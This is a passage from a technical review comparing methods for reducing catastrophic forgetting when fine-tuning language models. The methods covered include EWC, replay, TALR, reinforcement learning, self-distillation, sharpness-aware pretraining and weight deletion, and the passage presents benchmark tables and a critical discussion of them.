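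The protection did not extend to different wordings of the same instruction. The control examples used the same prompts as the test, and when the researchers reworded the training prompts, the average over the three controls fell from 67.0 to 33.7, barely above plain SFT's 32.3. The model had apparently learned to respond to particular sentences rather than keeping its general ability to follow such instructions.

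Suitable reference data may still not be enough for EWC to preserve an ability. When EWC used control examples to estimate the Fisher values, the model still lost its formality and gender controls. The researchers suggest that translation training only weakly changes the weights behind general abilities, so a moderate penalty can protect them. The formality and gender controls operate during translation, so the weights behind them receive strong gradients throughout training. As indirect evidence, they found that Fisher values from general and control examples were distributed almost identically across the model's layers.

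That comparison does not show which weights matter within a layer, and the researchers did not measure how far individual weights moved. The penalty may also have been too weak. The researchers report the same λ, 1,000, for both kinds of reference data, although the overall size of Fisher values can differ greatly between data sets. The drop in general ability to 58.1, not far above SFT, also fits this explanation. Testing several values of λ with the control examples would help decide between the two explanations.

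### EWC and feature penalties on a sequence of tasks

In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested the methods on horizontal forgetting. They trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the eight TRACE tasks, one after another.

Their own method penalises changes to features inside the model instead of changes to weights. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on the model's internal values, expresses those values as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to a single recognisable concept. The penalty for feature i is proportional to

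p_i · max(0, d_i − ε)²,

where d_i is the feature's average change, ε is a change that the method tolerates, and p_i is the importance of preserving the feature. Another term penalises the features that the new task uses if they change too little. One version stores no old data and protects the features that the current task does not use. The other stores the internal values for 200 examples per task and protects all features on those examples.

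In the table, "learned" is the average score on each task just after training on it, and "kept" is the average share of that score left at the end. "Final" is the average score at the end. All figures are averages of three runs, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Llama, kept | Llama, learned | Llama, final | Gemma, kept | Gemma, learned | Gemma, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8 | 60.7 | 55.6 | 69.3 | 56.4 | 37.9 |
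| EWC | 97.3 | 57.8 | 56.4 | 89.6 | 58.4 | 52.4 |
| Feature penalty, no old data | 93.0 | 62.0 | 57.5 | 93.2 | 58.0 | 53.9 |
| Feature penalty, stored values | 97.9 | 61.3 | 60.1 | 97.0 | 57.0 | 55.9 |
| 2% replay | – | – | – | 92.0 | 57.7 | 53.4 |
| 10% replay | – | – | – | 93.2 | 57.6 | 54.2 |
| O-LoRA | 95.6 | 62.8 | 60.2 | 96.5 | 64.8 | 62.7 |

With EWC, Llama kept 97.3% of what it had learned, but it also learned less than with any other method. Without protection, Llama lost only 5.1 points to forgetting, so EWC had little room to help. EWC reduced that loss by 3.7 points but also reduced learning by 2.9, a net gain of 0.8 that is smaller than the variation between unprotected runs. Without protection, Gemma forgot far more than Llama, and EWC raised its final score by 14.5 points. Replaying 10% of the old examples did slightly better than EWC, but the difference was about as large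 as the variation between runs.

Ning and colleagues tested several strengths of EWC on a separate validation set and chose λ = 100 for both models. On Gemma, raising λ to 10,000 increased retention to 99.1% but cut the learned score to 41.2. Most of the values they tested were ten times apart, so a better compromise may lie between them. They then used λ = 100 without further tuning on a sequence of ten biomedical tasks, where EWC gave no benefit, with a final score of 47.7 against 48.2 without protection.

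They argue that EWC struggles because each weight contributes to many unrelated concepts, so protecting a weight for one task also restricts the next. They estimated that protecting the most important neurons for one task restricts a second task's features 91 to 96% as much as the first task's, compared with 43 to 61% when protecting features instead. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the feature figure is based on the overlap between sets of features and the neuron figure on the directions in which the neurons act.

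Another of their results casts doubt on this explanation. In a single run on Gemma without the term that encourages useful features to change, the feature penalty reached a final score of 48.0, below EWC's 52.4. Adding that term raised the score to 53.8. So protecting features instead of weights did not beat EWC on its own, at least at the strength they used.

None of these scores measures the general abilities that Llama and Gemma had before the first task.

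### Old tasks preserved, programming lost

*Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* measures both kinds of forgetting on TRACE, with 1,000 examples per task. HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, measures an ability the model had before training on the sequence. The final task score covers the eight new tasks. The paper reports one result per method and task order and does not vary the strength of protection. The figures below are averages over the three task orders.

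| Method | Llama, HumanEval | Llama, final tasks | Llama, backward transfer | Qwen, HumanEval | Qwen, final tasks | Qwen, backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 29.7 | −16.6 | 59.8 | 44.9 | −8.9 |
| EWC | 0.8 | 34.7 | −9.4 | 58.1 | 45.0 | −8.5 |
| GEM | 0.0 | 36.8 | −9.9 | 56.1 | 42.8 | −6.7 |
| Learning without forgetting | 1.0 | 29.0 | −10.6 | 55.7 | 37.1 | −3.4 |
| Replay after each task | 0.4 | 40.0 | −2.4 | 55.9 | 49.1 | −0.7 |
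| Replay during training | 0.0 | 42.6 | −1.7 | 61.0 | 49.3 | −1.8 |

Replay was clearly the best of these methods at preserving earlier tasks, as it was in the three-task sequence of Ma and colleagues. But after fine-tuning with any of the methods, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 could write almost no correct programs. The replayed examples came from the new tasks, so they did little to protect its programming ability. Scores of exactly zero also suggest that the form of the answers changed, though the study does not examine this.

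Qwen 3, with 14 billion weights, kept its programming ability, as measured by HumanEval, about equally well with and without protection. It was trained for one pass through each task's data, whereas Llama was trained for five, so the shorter training may have preserved this ability more than any of the methods did. The cause is uncertain because the models also differ.

Learning without forgetting preserved image captioning much better. The researchers trained LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, on three types of question in a row. Its captioning score fell from 30.8 to 10.7 without protection but rose to 36.0 with learning without forgetting. However, the penalty prevented nearly all learning of counting questions, the last type in the sequence, on which LLaVA scored 2.1, compared with 43.0 without protection. Qwen's image model kept its captioning ability under the same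 method and still scored 40.9 on counting, so a penalty strength that suits one model can be far too high for another.

### Requirements and results by method

The table below lists what each method requires and gives one result showing its effect on old and new abilities. The results come from different experiments, mostly at a single strength, so they illustrate the methods rather than rank them. The examples for refusals, Verilog and safety training come from Alssum and colleagues, Marek and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues.

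| Method | Data needed | Extra memory | Extra computation | Retention | New-task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance penalty | None | Original weights | Very little | RoBERTa on medical text: no loss on SQuAD | All of the gain on MedNLI |
| EWC | Reference data, once | Original weights and Fisher values | Fisher estimate, then about 6% per step with LoRA | Llama 3.1 on Spanish: general ability fell 1.7 points instead of 11.0 | None in translation quality |
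| Output penalty on new inputs | None | Original model, already loaded with LoRA | One more run of the original model per batch | Llama 3.1 on Spanish: general ability fell 9.0 points instead of 11.0 | 0.1 points of translation quality |
| Output penalty on reference text | Text without correct answers, throughout training | Original model, already loaded with LoRA | About three times the total of plain training in Rongali and colleagues' setup | Llama 3.2 on Verilog: almost no forgetting on three knowledge tests | Slower or incomplete learning in small models near capacity |
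| Replay | Old examples or a substitute, throughout training | The stored examples | Depends on the share of old data; double with equal batches | Gemma on eight tasks, 10% replay: kept 93% of task scores instead of 69% | None measured |
| GEM or A-GEM | Old examples, throughout training | One gradient, or one per old task with GEM | About double with one constraint and equal batches | A-GEM on refusals during mathematics training: ASR of 0.9% instead of 66.0% | 2.2 points in mathematics, close to the margin of error |
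| OGPSA | Small reference sets, used repeatedly | One direction per reference set | 61% more training time | Qwen 2.5 in safety training: IFEval fell 1.3 points instead of 7.0 | 3.1 points on StrongReject |

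## Learning rate, training data and choice of weights as alternatives

Most of the experiments described so far compare a protective method with plain SFT at one learning rate and on one set of target answers. Changing the learning rate or the answers can reduce forgetting without any explicit constraint, so the benefit of a constraint should be measured against plain SFT with both chosen well.

### Training more gently

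In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 3 to 4 billion weights each on MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 medical calculations with worked solutions. They tried plain SFT and several remedies at two learning rates. The remedies include FLOW, which gives more weight to examples that are already easy for the model, and TALR, their own method. In the table, the new task is MedCalc, and general ability is the average score on IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval.

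| Method | New task, rate 10⁻⁶ | General ability, rate 10⁻⁶ | New task, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General ability, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| Distance penalty | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| Weight averaging | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |
| FLOW | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

Lowering the learning rate of plain SFT preserved 31 points of general ability but reduced the new-task score by 2.4 points. Adding a distance penalty at the higher rate preserved only 1.5 points, though the experiment used a single penalty strength, which may have been too weak. The LoRA results are weak evidence of how well LoRA works, because it usually needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. LoRA's general score on Gemma was also exactly 12.41 at both rates, so there was probably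 an error in those runs or in the table.

TALR (token-adaptive loss reweighting) multiplies the loss on each target token by p^(1/τ), where p is the probability the model currently gives that token. A lower limit keeps the weight from vanishing. Lin and colleagues derive the formula by minimising the weighted loss plus a term that stops the weights from concentrating on a few tokens. They set τ from the median loss in each batch, so τ falls as the model learns.

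In plain SFT, the upward push on a token's own output score is nine times as strong for a token with probability 0.1 as for one with probability 0.9. With τ = 0.5, TALR gives these tokens weights of 0.01 and 0.81, so the push for the harder token becomes a ninth as strong as for the easier one, unless the lower limit raises the harder token's weight.

At the higher learning rate, TALR kept 12 points more general ability than plain SFT but scored 1.7 points lower on the new task. Plain SFT at the lower rate kept 19 points more general ability than TALR at the higher rate, and scored 0.8 points lower on the new task. At the lower rate, adding TALR raised general ability by 2.5 points but lowered the new-task score by 3.3. Lin and colleagues conclude that no method they tried removes the trade-off. They also write that TALR consistently beat the other methods, but on Gemma at the higher rate,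 FLOW was slightly better on both measures.

Their theoretical explanation is a limit on the rise in the old loss. For a fixed improvement Δ on the new task, the rise is at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ,

where λ is the size of each step, measured by how far it changes the output probabilities, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term and leave the first alone, so even the guarantee allows some forgetting. It is also only an upper limit. In the two-weight example, plain gradient descent follows the same diagonal at any learning rate below 1, so the rate makes no difference to the trade-off. The benefit in real models must come from something the example lacks, such as noisy batches, Adam's rescaling or curvature that changes along the way.

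Under a second theorem, the largest safe step shrinks with the square root of the number of low-probability tokens per example. This agrees with an experiment on classifying shopping results, in which models tolerated the higher learning rate when trained on labels alone but not when trained on reasoning followed by a label.

A low learning rate can limit learning of the new task much more than it did on MedCalc. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* reports results for a 4-billion-weight Qwen 3 model trained on Galician. With ordinary SFT, the model lost 14.3 points on average over four general tests, and its win rate against the original model, adjusted for ties, was 89.0%. A small learning rate cut the loss to 0.7 points but also cut the win rate to 77.5%. TALR did no better, with the same win rate and a loss of 0.9 points. With the distance penalty, the model's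 win rate was 92.0%, but it lost 18.6 points, more than with SFT alone. On a second model, the small rate cut the general loss from 8.5 to 1.8 points and lowered the win rate only from 97.0% to 94.0%.

### Reinforcement learning and the change in outputs

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, whereas SFT usually trains it on answers from people or another model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two on a 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model, with mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use as new tasks. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. They ran each method dozens of times to plot the trade-off between learning new tasks and keeping prior abilities. Reinforcement learning improved the model on the new tasks with little change in its prior abilities, while with SFT the model had to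 lose some of those abilities to reach the same scores. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

However, the SFT curves may make reinforcement learning's advantage look larger than it is. The lowest SFT learning rate in the sweep was 10⁻⁵, ten times the rate that worked well for Lin and colleagues, so the sweep probably left out the lower-rate runs that might have closed the gap.

To find out what drives the difference, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small experiment in which many answers are equally right. They first trained a three-layer network on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing. For a digit, any label of the correct parity counted as correct, so a 6 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothing.

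One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used two labels for each parity. Reinforcement learning rewarded any label of the correct parity. The network trained this way again forgot less than with SFT at the same accuracy.

Forgetting in all these runs followed one curve when plotted against KL(original ‖ fine-tuned), measured on the new task's images. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation. Longer or faster training both changes outputs and damages old abilities, so some correlation was expected. The shared curve across different training methods and labels is more persuasive evidence. The Fisher-weighted change in weights, which is close to what EWC penalises, explained only 58%, even though Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher values on old-task inputs. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

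They then worked out which correct labels would change the network least. Suppose that, for a picture of an even digit, the original network assigns a probability of 0.3 to label 4, 0.1 to each other even label, and 0.3 to the odd labels combined. The least disruptive correct distribution sets the odd labels to zero and divides each even label's probability by 0.7. Its divergence from the original, KL(new ‖ original), is log(1/0.7) ≈ 0.36. Always answering 0 is just as accurate, but its divergence is log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30. SFT on labels drawn from the least disruptive distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

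A distillation test supported the same conclusion. SFT on outputs from a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between accuracy and forgetting. Training on fixed data can therefore be safe if the answers are close enough to those the original model would have produced.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised setting, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to whichever correct solution has the smallest KL(new ‖ original). The proof assumes that the set of output distributions the model can produce has a geometric property that neural networks generally lack. It also concerns KL(new ‖ original), although KL(original ‖ new) predicted forgetting slightly better (96% against 93%). It remains unexplained why a change in outputs on the new task should damage an unrelated ability.

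In the translation experiments described earlier, a KL penalty on new-task inputs reduced the loss of general ability only from 11.0 to 9.0 points. If this divergence determined forgetting in every setting, the penalty should have helped much more.

### On-policy data

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, but attributed this to on-policy data, meaning text the model generates during its own training. The table shows their results for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. "Gain" is the improvement on the new task and "loss" is the average drop on other tests, in percentage points. SFT used correct answers from a 70-billion-weight Llama model. REINFORCE is a simpler algorithm than GRPO and does not compare each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same question.

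| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss | REINFORCE: gain | REINFORCE: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but mostly forgot just as little, so GRPO's comparison of rewards is not what prevents forgetting. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO also made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the chemistry task, where a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while a method that also learned from other models' wrong answers behaved like SFT.

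Chen and colleagues disagree with Shenfeld and colleagues about the role of KL divergence, reporting that its link with forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. They do not disagree about the KL penalty, which both groups did without. A penalty can be unnecessary because on-policy training already keeps the divergence small.

One result from Chen and colleagues is harder to reconcile with *RL's Razor*. They had the original model answer each question, kept the correct answers and used them for SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that sampling from a model and discarding the wrong answers gives the distribution closest to that model among those containing only correct answers. Yet the model Chen and colleagues trained this way forgot severely. It may have memorised the few sampled answers instead of learning the distribution they came from, and the default learning rate of 10⁻⁴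 would have made that worse. At 10⁻⁵ it forgot less but did not reach the same new-task score, even after ten passes through the data.

Iterative SFT, which generates new answers at the start of each pass, matched or exceeded the new-task accuracy of ordinary SFT with mild or no forgetting. It also does not need to generate text at every training step.

Chen and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a model made of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Training only on samples from the new task stretches the second curve and then takes probability away from the first, while on-policy training mostly shifts the second curve into position. If the model has only one curve, the ranking reverses, and on-policy training loses slightly more of the old overlap (0.70 against 0.64). The explanation therefore depends on the old and new abilities already being separate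 in the model.

### Learning from demonstrations on the model's own answers

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) uses on-policy data, meaning answers the model generates itself, for tasks that come with fixed example answers. The model first answers a question. A slowly updated copy of the model, with the example answer in its prompt, then computes next-token probabilities at each position in the model's answer, and the model learns to match them.

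In *Learning without Overwriting*, Uemura and Suzuki (2026) offer a theory of why self-distillation might cause less forgetting than SFT. They treat reasoning as a walk through a graph of statements, in which some steps are routine rewordings and others are the difficult moves a task requires. The copy of the model receives a hint that lists only the difficult moves. They prove that, with this hint, self-distillation changes the model's choices only where those moves begin, whereas SFT changes them at every point along the example path. Different tasks share the routine steps, so SFT can overwrite the choices an earlier task needs at those steps.

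Much of this conclusion follows directly from their assumptions that tasks can conflict only over routine steps and that the hint leaves out exactly those steps. In practice, SDFT usually gives its copy a whole example answer. Still, the theory shows a weakness in TALR, which reduces the weight of a low-probability token whether it expresses a new and necessary idea or merely reflects the author's choice of phrase. An ideal hint would include the new idea and leave out the phrasing.

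Joshi and colleagues tested whether SDFT keeps its advantage over SFT when SFT's settings are well chosen. They trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 on three tasks and chose the settings for each method that maximised the gain on the new task minus the loss of prior ability.

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss | SDFT: gain | SDFT: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
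| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT did about as well as SDFT on the first two tasks but clearly worse on the bar exam, where it gained 7.3 points and SDFT gained 18.5 with at most 3 points of forgetting allowed. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates on all three tasks, although it also caused severe forgetting at the highest rates.

Joshi and colleagues also revisited the most severe case in Chen and colleagues' study, Llama trained on MMLU. With other settings, SFT matched GRPO's score on the new task with essentially no loss of prior abilities. Much of the 38.5-point loss in the earlier table therefore came from the settings, not the source of the answers.

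A constraint has to beat plain SFT with the learning rate and batch size chosen for both gain and retention. Choosing them requires tests of prior abilities, because neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished runs with high forgetting from runs with little. Starting with the smallest batch, Joshi and colleagues searched for the highest learning rate that kept forgetting below 2 points, which took four runs per task instead of 21. The search found the best setting for two tasks and came within 2.7 points of it on the third, measured as gain minus forgetting.

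### A starting point that forgets less

A developer can also prepare a model for fine-tuning before anyone knows the new task. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from the same quadratic approximation as EWC. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the old loss rises by about

½‖Δ‖² κ,

where κ is the curvature of the old loss in the direction of Δ. In the two-weight example, the move to (1, 1) has ‖Δ‖² = 2 and κ = 5.05. If pre-training had instead ended at a point where the curvature in a was 2 and not 10, the same move would raise the old loss by 1.05 instead of 5.05.

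Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) steers training towards weights where small changes raise the loss only slightly. At each step, it moves the weights a short way in a direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the weights from before the move. This requires two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation.

Watts and colleagues pre-trained models with 20 to 150 million weights, using either sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) or AdamW, and fine-tuned them on five data sets over a range of learning rates. Fine-tuning 60-million-weight models on code to the same loss raised their loss on the pre-training data by 0.1 if they were pre-trained with SAM and by 0.5 if they were pre-trained with AdamW. The benefit of SAM was smallest on general instructions, which were the most similar to the pre-training text. SAM still helped when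 the models compared had equal loss before fine-tuning, so the benefit was not simply a result of SAM models being less trained.

A higher peak learning rate in pre-training also reduced later forgetting, as did a shorter period of lowering the rate at the end, even where these changes made the original model slightly worse. This is the opposite of the advice for fine-tuning, which is to use a lower learning rate.

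Applying SAM only late in training takes much less compute than using it throughout. Watts and colleagues took an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights that had already seen 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the SAM version had lost 31% less on general benchmarks than the version with standard training. In the small models, EWC also gave a better trade-off curve when fine-tuning started from a SAM model than from an AdamW model. Someone who downloads a finished model can use EWC but cannot redo its pre-training.

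### Learning by deleting weights

Deletion Tuning, the method of Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, restricts fine-tuning to a single operation, setting weights to zero. It works on one matrix in each block of the model, the gate projection, which controls how strongly the block's internal values pass through. Each weight W in that matrix gets a trainable number G, and during training the model uses

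W · σ(αG),

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The factor α increases until σ is almost a switch. At the end, the weight keeps its original value if G is positive and becomes zero otherwise.

In the main reinforcement-learning runs, the method deleted fewer than 0.05% of all weights. This raised an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model's GSM8K score from 60.3% to 83.6%, compared with 83.2% for full fine-tuning. Smaller models learned less. A 1-billion-weight model scored 54.4% with deletion and 60.5% with full fine-tuning.

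Lu and colleagues measured six prior abilities in three Llama models during this training. With deletion, the average score stayed within one point of the original. It ended 1.3 to 3.1 points lower with full fine-tuning, and dropped by up to 5.4 points with LoRA and with training on a random subset of weights. One random subset was also about 0.05% of all weights, so changing few weights is not enough to prevent forgetting. The KL divergence on the new task stayed at or below 0.05 with deletion but reached 1.0 to 1.5 with full fine-tuning in the smallest and largest models, which fits the pattern in *RL's Razor*.

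This comparison used only one learning rate for each method, so full fine-tuning at a lower rate might have preserved as much of the model's earlier ability. Lu and colleagues also showed that deletion can match full fine-tuning in SFT on a 3-billion-weight model, but they did not measure forgetting in that experiment. Protection matters most in SFT because its targets can differ much more from the model's own answers.

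### When these alternatives are unavailable

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers and a model that sometimes gets them right. GRPO compares several answers to the same question, so if all of them are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. A company with a few thousand documents in its house style may have no automatic way to score answers, and facts that are new to the model will rarely appear in text it generates. SDFT can use such documents as demonstrations, but it has to generate an answer for every example, and the copy of the model that sees the demonstration must be able to make good use of it.

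Reinforcement learning can also make a model lose abilities. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues found that open-source reasoning models had lost core abilities such as perception, and they warn that long training without regularisation carries this risk. Constraints may therefore be useful in reinforcement learning too.

Any developer can lower the learning rate, but the Galician results show how much less of the new task the model may then learn. When a developer needs the higher rate, replay may keep the loss of earlier abilities tolerable, as it did in Marek and colleagues' small models. Constraints can also improve on plain SFT over a range of settings. For almost every plain SFT run in the translation experiments, there was an EWC run that did better on both translation and general ability.

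A low learning rate also can't protect one old ability more than another. With EWC, a developer who cares most about refusals can estimate the Fisher values on refusals.
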